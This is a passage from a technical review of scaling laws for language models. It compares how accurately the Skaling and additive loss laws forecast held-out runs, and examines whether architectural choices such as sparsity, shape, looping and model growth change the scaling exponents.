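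The advantage also depends on the data. On seven Farseer runs with more parameters (up to 25 billion) and more text than any run in the fit, the errors were 2.31% for the Skaling law and 2.46% for the additive law. On three similar runs from Meta's own set of models, the errors were 0.70% for the Skaling law and 5.17% for the additive law. For models trained on code and for the original Chinchilla measurements, the fitted k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two laws were about equally accurate.

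The researchers studied the slopes of the Farseer loss surface before choosing a formula, so the held-out runs may have influenced their choice. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, by a separate group, avoids this problem by taking the formula as given. It fits the formula to models with 48 million to 983 million parameters, then predicts the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for various lengths. The root-mean-square error was 0.0056 nats, against 0.0174 for the additive law, and was only about twice the variation between seeds in the same project. The larger model is also slightly wider for its depth than any in the fit, with an aspect ratio of 85 compared with 32 to 64. The group cautions that it extrapolated over roughly an order of magnitude, and that it is unclear whether the law holds at much larger scales.

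Better forecasts did not confirm the additive law's exponents. With unlimited data, the Skaling law's size term falls as N^(−kα), so the product kα is the number to compare with the additive law's α:

| Runs | Size exponent, additive law | Size exponent kα, Skaling law | Irreducible loss, additive law | Irreducible loss, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Meta's own | 0.34 | 0.23 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
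| OpenEuroLLM | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 1.03 |

The law that predicts better has a much smaller size exponent in all three cases, and a lower irreducible loss to compensate. An exponent from one formula therefore can't be used in the other, however well either predicts. *Skaling* warns against reading the irreducible loss of 0.03 as evidence that loss can fall almost to zero, because none of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off.

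### Constants borrowed from another family

The largest survey of forecasts across model families, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025), predates these tests. It covers losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families. The researchers fitted over 1,000 additive laws, typically to predict the loss of the largest model in a family from the losses of the smaller ones. The lowest error they could usually get was about 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one.

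Choshen and colleagues considered 4% error close to the practical limit, since published differences between random seeds reached 3.5%. More recent studies have achieved much lower errors, probably in part because each trained its own models with a consistent recipe and carefully chosen settings, whereas Choshen and colleagues had to use models that developers had released. They also treated intermediate checkpoints as finished runs, although the learning rate had often not yet fallen to its final value. Including these checkpoints still improved their forecasts, provided that they dropped those from roughly the first 10 billion tokens of each run.

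Fitting a scaling law to a new model family may not require a full set of training runs. Choshen and colleagues took the size constants A and α from another group's fit and estimated the other three constants from checkpoints of a single model in the new family. For OLMo, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when made from models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The size of the extrapolation alone doesn't explain the larger OPT errors, because the last OPT forecast extrapolates by a factor of six and the OLMo forecast by a factor of seven. The borrowed constants also failed for a family of T5 models.

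The fitted exponents differed widely between families, but A and α rose together, as did B and β. Three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.49% of the variation. Some of the apparent differences between families may therefore arise because the constants offset one another within each fit. These results do not test the effect of model shape, because the parameter count determined the depth and width in every family.

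### Two hybrid designs

Comparing architectures requires laws that predict well for several designs at once. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public platform for this purpose, meant to collect many designs, but the published laws cover only Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Both are hybrids in which one layer in four uses full attention. In Qwen3.5, the other three are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of the text in a fixed-size memory. In OLMo3, they are attention layers that look back at most 4,096 tokens.

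The paper fits the Skaling formula separately to each design, leaving all the exponents free. The "fixed slope" it describes applies to the training settings, where it makes the best learning rate grow as the square root of the batch size.

Wang and colleagues fitted the laws to runs of up to 10²⁰ operations, then used the same constants to predict the loss of four runs with 2 to 9.8 times as much compute. The mean error was 0.33% for the part of the law that depends on model size and data, and 0.32% with the correction for learning rate and batch size. Two of the four models were larger than any in the fit.

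The individual errors were +0.18% and +0.31% for Qwen3.5, and −0.30% and −0.49% for OLMo3. Because the errors have opposite signs, they add up in a comparison of the two designs. At 10²¹ operations, the laws predict best losses of 2.4706 for Qwen3.5 and 2.4726 for OLMo3, a gap of 0.002 nats. If each law has the same percentage error there as on its largest test run, the real gap is about 0.022 nats, or eleven times the prediction. The predicted gap at 10²⁰ operations is 0.026 nats, so the laws imply that Qwen3.5's advantage almost disappears with ten times the compute, while the test runs suggest that it shrinks only slightly. Two runs per design are too few to settle this, but they show how small errors in the predicted losses can cause a large error in the predicted gap.

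In a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 1.2 billion parameters eleven times, using different learning rates and batch sizes. Each run used about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest fitted runs at that size. The law overestimated the loss every time, by about 1% on average, and the run with the lowest predicted loss had the highest actual loss.

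Shape hardly varies within either design. All the Qwen3.5 models have an aspect ratio of exactly 64, and the OLMo3 models range from 64 to 80.

### Unseen sparsity

Few studies test a loss law at a sparsity left out of the fit. Abnar and colleagues left out their 98% sparse models and show the result as a plot of predicted against measured loss. Sarkar and colleagues held out models that are larger than the fitted ones but not sparser.

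The strictest test at a new sparsity predicts training settings instead of loss. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, used 1,800 runs to find how the best learning rate and batch size change with the share of experts that each token uses, written p here. For training compute C and D tokens, they obtained

best learning rate = 0.834 C^(−0.139) p^0.136

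best batch size in tokens = 6.48 D^0.518 p^(−0.084)

Each fitted model used all, 1/4, 1/16 or 1/32 of its experts. The target model had 12 billion total parameters, used 1/64 of its experts, and trained on 159 billion tokens, more than any fitted run. Tian and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at its losses. Under the laws, its learning rate should be 43% lower and its batch size 42% larger than those of a dense model given the same compute and text.

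The predicted settings fell within the range where the target's loss was close to its lowest. Two older laws that ignore p, refitted to the same runs, gave settings whose loss was only 0.10% and 0.14% higher. The researchers count settings within 0.1% of the lowest loss as near-optimal, so the result barely distinguishes the new law from the older two. They also tested only one target and were unable to repeat their grid of runs with other seeds.

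A second test left out each level of sparsity in turn. The predicted learning rate was typically off by 11%, compared with 28% for a law without p, which is clearer evidence that sparsity matters. A version whose compute exponent varies with sparsity did equally well. Tian and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, so the common exponent is still an assumption.

One of their control experiments supports the laws less than they suggest. Using four of 64 experts instead of two lowered both the best learning rate and the best batch size, which they call consistent with the laws. The batch size did move in the predicted direction, but the learning rate should have risen slightly. Doubling p should raise it by 10%, and the extra compute, which is less than double, can only partly cancel that. The grid of tested learning rates may be too coarse to detect such a small rise.

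### Unseen shapes

The broadest attempt to predict new combinations of depth, width, sparsity and expansion ratio comes from Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*. They wanted to choose models for cars and robots, and trained 170 architectures on 10 billion tokens each. With v for the size of the keys and values that each layer stores per token, and p again for the share of experts used, their law has the form

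L = E + c₁/ℓ^a + (c₂ p^1.09 m^0.33 + c₃/m^0.97)/r^b + c₄/v^d

Unlike the feed-forward sweeps, this fit gives the expansion ratio r its own exponent. The law has no data term because every model trained on the same amount of text.

The law explained 95.2% of the variance in loss on held-out architectures, compared with 97.5% on the fitted ones. The paper's text lists 120 fitted and 17 held-out architectures, but one of its figures lists 138 and 32. Each architecture was trained only once, so none of the held-out ones were used in the fit, though they come from the same design space as the fitted ones.

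An R² of 0.952 means the typical error is 22% of the standard deviation of the held-out losses. If that standard deviation were 0.2 nats, for example, the error would be 0.04 nats. Much of the variation in loss probably comes from model size, and a law based on parameter count alone would also predict that part. Sun and colleagues do not report how well such a law does. They trained every model with the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some shapes better than others.

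Sun and colleagues describe their exponents as stable and consistent across depth, width, sparsity and feed-forward size, but a single fit cannot show that. One of the exponents is also implausible outside the fitted range. The term with m^0.33 grows with width, so beyond some width the law predicts that a wider dense model has a higher loss. The law may summarize small on-device models well, but it can't hold for much larger ones.

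Liu and colleagues split their data at random, so nearly every shape appears in both the fitting set and the test set. Bian and colleagues used smaller models to predict how new shapes would perform at 1 billion parameters, but overestimated the advantage of their recommended shape.

None of these studies removes every model with a given aspect ratio or expansion ratio, refits the law, and reports the error on the removed models. The Gemstones would allow this test for aspect ratio, for example by leaving out all the shallowest models. It would be useful to compare the error with that of a law that uses only parameter count, fitted to the same runs. If a law with terms for depth and width did not predict the loss of the removed models more accurately, those terms would be of little use for choosing a new shape.

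### Errors compared with the effects of architecture

The table groups the main tests by what they left out. An error in nats is a root-mean-square error.

| Left out | Study | Held-out models | Distance from the fitted range | Error | Rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | *Skaling*, Farseer runs | 112 runs | Most compute at each of 14 token ratios | 0.60% | Additive, 2.34% |
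| Larger scale | *Skaling*, Farseer runs | 7 runs, up to 25 billion parameters | Beyond fitted sizes and tokens | 2.31% | Additive, 2.46% |
| Larger scale | *Skaling*, Meta's runs | 3 runs, up to 10.8 billion parameters | Beyond fitted sizes and tokens | 0.70% | Additive, 5.17% |
| Larger scale | *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 1.7 billion parameters | 1.7 times the largest fitted size | 0.0056 nats | Additive, 0.0174 nats |
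| Larger scale | McLeish and colleagues | Over 1.8 billion parameters | About twice the size | 0.63% | None |
| Larger scale | Wang and colleagues, *ArchSpace* | 4 runs of two designs | 2 to 10 times the compute | 0.33% | None |
| Larger scale | Sarkar and colleagues | Largest 10% by active parameters | Same shapes | 0.0078 nats | Separate fits by expert size, 0.0002 to 0.0037 nats |
| New family | Choshen and colleagues | OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 7 times the size | Under 1% | None |
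| New family | Choshen and colleagues | OPT, 175 billion parameters | 6 to 20 times the size | 15 to 37% | None |
| Unseen sparsity | Tian and colleagues | 12 billion parameters, 1/64 of experts used | Half the smallest fitted share | No loss predicted | Two laws without sparsity |
| New combinations | Sun and colleagues | 17 or 32 architectures | Same design space | R² of 0.952 | None |
| Random runs | Liu and colleagues | A fifth of 203 runs | None | 0.40% | None |

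Errors below 1% look small partly because they are percentages of the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. For a model with 10⁹ parameters trained on 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens, the 2024 refit gives a loss of 2.53 nats, so an error of 0.60% is 0.015 nats. That is 2% of the reducible loss and 4% of the term for model size, or about as much as the loss would fall with 13% more parameters.

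Many differences between architectures are not much larger:

| Change in architecture | Difference in loss, nats |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 shape to Panda shape, 1 billion parameters | 0.021 |
| OLMo3 to Qwen3.5, predicted at 10²⁰ operations | 0.026 |
| Best aspect ratio to 20 or 180 | up to 0.036 |
| 32 layers to 179, 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP | about 0.05 |
| Dense to 32 experts, 1 billion active parameters, predicted | 0.122 |

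The third row takes the 5% limit on reducible loss that Liu and Gore calculated and applies it to the same 10⁹-parameter model. With an error of 0.015 nats, one could detect the benefit of 32 experts but not choose confidently between the Llama and Panda shapes. The additive law's error of 2.34%, or 0.059 nats, would hide everything in the table except the last row. Even on the models used to fit it, the law in *The Depth Delusion* has a typical error more than three times as large as the harm from depth that the paper highlights.

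The error in a single forecast can overstate the error in comparing two designs, because errors that the designs share cancel. Choshen and colleagues point out that their error measure does not account for this. The cancellation has to be checked, however, because it did not happen for Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. In the test by Bian and colleagues, the predicted difference between shapes was wrong by 0.015 nats, about 70% of the measured difference. Few studies report the error in the predicted difference, which is the error that matters for choosing an architecture.

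## Theory and experiment on whether design changes the exponent

A design that beats another at one size may have a lower coefficient or a higher exponent, and the two save very different amounts of compute at large scale. Suppose the reducible loss of the best model for a compute budget C falls as C^(−1/6). A design that lowers the coefficient by 5% reaches any given loss with 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735 times the compute, a saving of about 26% at every scale. A second design matches the original at 10²⁰ operations but has an exponent 5% higher, 0.175 instead of 0.167. Its saving grows from nothing at 10²⁰ operations to 20% at 10²² and 42% at 10²⁵. It exceeds the first design's saving above about 6 × 10²² operations, far beyond the budgets of most experiments on architecture.

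*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) gave an early sign that exponents might differ between designs. It compared ten designs, including mixture-of-experts models and models that reuse the same layers, and found that the best design changed with scale. Loss curves with the same exponent and irreducible loss can never cross, so the designs must have differed in at least one of the two, unless the training settings suited some designs better at some sizes.

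### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore argue that all current language models share the same exponents, and that changes to architecture or data affect only the coefficients. The argument has five premises:

1. **Width.** A model represents far more features of text than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the resulting loss also falls as 1/m.
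2. **Depth.** The loss from limited depth falls as 1/ℓ, through the averaging of errors across layers described earlier.
3. **Training time.** The next token is often fairly predictable, so the model must learn sharply peaked probabilities. The softmax produces these only when the scores differ greatly, and the gradients shrink as the model gets closer. The loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In a single pass through the text, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D.
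4. **Addition.** The three terms add up, because interactions between them are small in large, well-trained models.
5. **Generality.** These mechanisms don't depend on the details of the text or the layers.

With the best ratio of width to depth, the width and depth terms combine into N^(−1/3). When compute is also divided optimally, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), with half of it coming from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models and looped models, which run the same layers more than once, to keep these exponents if the mechanisms are unchanged. The coefficients may change, especially the one for depth.

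They mostly fix the exponents in their fits, but they also report what happens when the exponents are free:

| Runs | Width | Depth | Model size | Training time or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pythia, four models | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

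These values are near the predictions, but the Chinchilla width exponent is two standard errors below its prediction and the Farseer size exponent is more than three below. The standard errors are probably too small, because they don't account for the choice of runs. This Chinchilla fit leaves out the ten runs with the least text, while the earlier inverse-depth fit used a different selection of runs and gave exponents of 0.98 for width and 0.30 for data. The size exponent also depends on the additive formula. On the Farseer runs, the Skaling law, with a size exponent of 0.13, predicted held-out losses better.

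The fifth premise has the least support. Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer are all dense transformers of ordinary shape, so their agreement suggests that the exponents depend little on the training text and recipe, but it is only a weak test of whether they depend on architecture. The coefficients do vary between families. The depth coefficient is 7.26 ± 1.11 for Pythia and 2.98 ± 0.21 for Chinchilla, which puts the best aspect ratios at 37 and 64 respectively.

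Exponents that are fixed in this sense could still change if a new design replaced the underlying mechanism. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* estimates the possible gains. If layers did different jobs instead of averaging out each other's errors, the depth term might shrink exponentially, and the reducible loss could fall as C^(−1/5). Avoiding the slow approach to peaked probabilities, perhaps by first choosing a small group of likely tokens, could give C^(−1/3), and doing both could give C^(−1/2). These are best cases for designs that don't yet exist. The possibility of replacing a mechanism also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a design with a better exponent might have done just that. A fair test would have to measure the mechanism as well as the loss.

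### Exponents set by the data

The more common theoretical view is that power laws in loss come from power laws in the data. If some features of text are much more frequent than others and a model learns the frequent ones first, the loss exponent depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones.

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* works this out exactly for a simplified transformer, with separate terms for depth and width. Each context contains P example pairs (x, y) that follow a linear rule, and the model must predict y for a new x. The rule changes from one context to the next. The main result assumes that:

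- attention is linear, with no softmax, and training minimises squared error;
- every training context is new;
- the variance of the inputs along their k-th principal direction falls as k^(−ν), and these directions are rotated at random in each context;
- the part of the target that lies beyond the first k directions falls as k^(−νs);
- a fixed projection to m dimensions represents the model's width.

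The trained model then performs gradient descent on the examples in its context, one step per layer. After t training steps its loss is approximately

L ≈ c_t/t^(s/(2+s)) + c_m/m^(νs) + c_ℓ/ℓ^s + c_P/P^(νs)

The data determine every exponent through s and ν. At fixed compute, the best depth grows as m^ν, so a constant aspect ratio is optimal only if ν = 1. If the principal directions are the same in every context, the model can memorise them, so one layer is enough when contexts are long and the depth term disappears.

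With s = 1 and ν just above 1, this formula gives exponents of 1/3 for training time and about 1 for both width and depth, the same values Liu and Gore predict. Fits to ordinary text therefore can't distinguish the two theories, even if they match those values perfectly. Training on text with very different statistics could distinguish them, because only the data-based theory predicts that the exponents would change.

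Design can also change the time exponent in this theory. The formula above assumes that training adjusts the product of the attention matrices directly. If training instead adjusts each matrix separately, from small initial values, the time exponent becomes 5s/(5s + 2), which at s = 1 is 5/7 rather than 1/3. The depth exponent stays the same. However, the theory leaves out the softmax and cross-entropy loss that produce the one-third exponent in Liu and Gore's account. The paper's experiments with softmax attention show that depth still helps, but they don't confirm the exponents for language.

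Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may hold at a different stage of training. One calculation from the statistics of language predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. They say this matches early training, while the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3.

### Growing and looped models

The most direct evidence against fixed exponents comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They divided each transformer into an early, a middle and a late group of layers and changed three things:

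- A boundary operator normalises the vector between groups and adds back the output of the early group.
- The middle group runs twice, either with the same weights (looping) or with a separate copy of the layers for each pass.
- In the growing models, the number of middle passes rises from two to four partway through training.

They trained eight designs on web text at seven or eight sizes each, with compute budgets of up to about 10²⁰ operations. The table shows how many times as much compute the standard transformer needs to reach the same loss. The values for the two looped designs at 10¹⁸ operations, and for the fixed looped design at 10²⁰, are calculated from published ratios.

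| Design | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, two looped passes | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, two separate passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, looped, growing | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, separate, growing | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The eighth design, which grows without the operator, also improved on its fixed counterpart. A constant ratio suggests a better coefficient, while a rising ratio suggests a better exponent. By that measure, the operator and growth both improve the exponent, but sharing weights does not. Separate passes are better than looped ones by nearly the same factor at both budgets, which fits Liu and Gore's prediction for looping.

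The fitted compute exponent is 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the best growing design. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, they are 0.1095 and 0.1146. The differences look statistically clear given the reported standard errors of less than 0.001, but Chen and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss from the standard transformer alone and treated it as exact for every design. If the growing design had the same exponent as the standard transformer but an irreducible loss about 0.06 nats lower, its fitted curve would be about as steep as the one reported.

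Tuning is another concern, though the study handles it better than most. Each design has its own settings, ratio of tokens to parameters and rule for lowering the learning rate with size. When the operator-only model used the standard transformer's settings, its loss rose by 0.008 nats at the base size and its advantage stopped growing with scale. Remaining tuning errors could still matter because the measured effect is small. Over the hundredfold range of compute, the difference between exponents of 0.1113 and 0.1168 changes the loss by about 0.02 nats, while a learning rate wrong by a factor of two raises it by about 0.015. The standard transformer's learning-rate rule came from models with 210 to 330 million parameters, but the largest model had 1.8 billion.

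The operator's effect also depends on the model's shape. The main models all have an aspect ratio of 128, about twice the value that several other studies found best. At a ratio of 64, the operator's advantage no longer grew with scale. It was also constant when the models grew only in width. Chen and colleagues think that the operator keeps late layers useful, which matters more as models get deeper. If so, the exponent depends on both the design and how the model's shape changes with scale.

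### The comparison with GPT-3

Chen and colleagues then trained a model on FineWeb-Edu that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters during training, using about eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. It scored 0.3865 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks scaled so that random guessing scores zero, compared with 0.3852 for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training took 1.23 × 10²¹ operations, about 19 times fewer than the 2.31 × 10²² used for GPT-3.

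The two models did not train on comparable data. GPT-3 used a collection from 2020, and its CORE score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative. When both designs train on FineWeb-Edu, their fits predict that a standard transformer needs 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing one to reach various GPT-3 scores. The remaining factor of five to eight would come from better text, other improvements since 2020 and differences in evaluation. On the less filtered FineWeb collection, the growing design would need 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as on FineWeb-Edu.

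The model's loss, which is more relevant to the exponent, was 0.03 nats below the forecast, so the growing design kept improving at least as fast as expected. But over an eightfold extrapolation, raising the exponent from 0.1095 to 0.1146 lowers the reducible loss by only about 1%, or less than 0.01 nats, which is at most a third of the forecast error. No standard transformer was trained with the same budget, so the reported 1.8-fold advantage at this scale relies on an extrapolated baseline. If a standard transformer would also have had a lower loss than forecast, the advantage might not have grown at all.

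### Looped experts and variable widths

*SMELT* (2026) tests looping in mixture-of-experts models by running the middle half of the layers twice. The looped and ordinary models closely match in compute per token, total non-embedding parameters and memory for stored keys and values. Across four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models' loss fell faster with compute, saving 6.8 to 18.0% of the compute. The range of sizes makes this stronger evidence than most, but the comparison doesn't isolate looping because, as Wang (2026) points out in *Coupled Scaling*, the matched models also differ in width, number of experts and attention. Separate fits for the two designs can also differ in irreducible loss, so a growing saving doesn't by itself establish a better exponent.

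*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. It tests a design with narrower middle layers and wider early and late layers, keeping total parameters the same. Fitted curves suggest that this design reaches the loss of an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model with 22% less compute. The paper also describes the design's exponent as slightly steeper and suggests that the gap might widen at larger sizes.

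| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, variable width | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | 0.022 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | 0.039 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | 0.036 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | 0.025 |

The difference grows at first and then shrinks. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of loss and published compute for each design gives exponents of 0.0500 and 0.0506, with standard errors of about 0.001 and 0.002. The variable-width design has a lower loss at every size, but these four pairs give no reason to think its exponent is different.

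### What would count as a change

As in the comparisons of sparse and dense models, a small change in exponent is hard to measure mainly because the irreducible loss must also be estimated. For a rough calculation, suppose each design has eight runs spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, with a reducible loss of 1.2 nats in the middle of the range and random scatter of 0.003 nats, about the variation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM project. The standard error of the exponent is 0.0006 if the irreducible loss is known, but 0.008 if it must be estimated from the same runs. When it is estimated separately for each design, the standard error of the difference between two designs is 0.011, twice the difference of 0.0055 that Chen and colleagues found. Spreading the runs over a ten-thousandfold range would lower this standard error to about 0.003, and a difference of 0.0055 would only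 just be detectable.

A claim that a design has a better exponent should hold whether the fit gives each design its own irreducible loss or uses a shared one, and after each design is tuned at the largest sizes as well as the smallest.

A direct comparison at larger scale would be more useful for planning and would not require estimating the irreducible loss. On FineWeb-Edu, the growing design had a 1.6-fold advantage at 10²⁰ operations. If only its coefficient is better, the advantage should still be 1.6 at 10²² operations, but the fitted exponents imply almost 2.0. The difference between these predictions is about 0.012 nats, roughly three times the random error in comparing two single runs. Testing them would require training a well-tuned model of each design with 10²² operations, ideally with several seeds.
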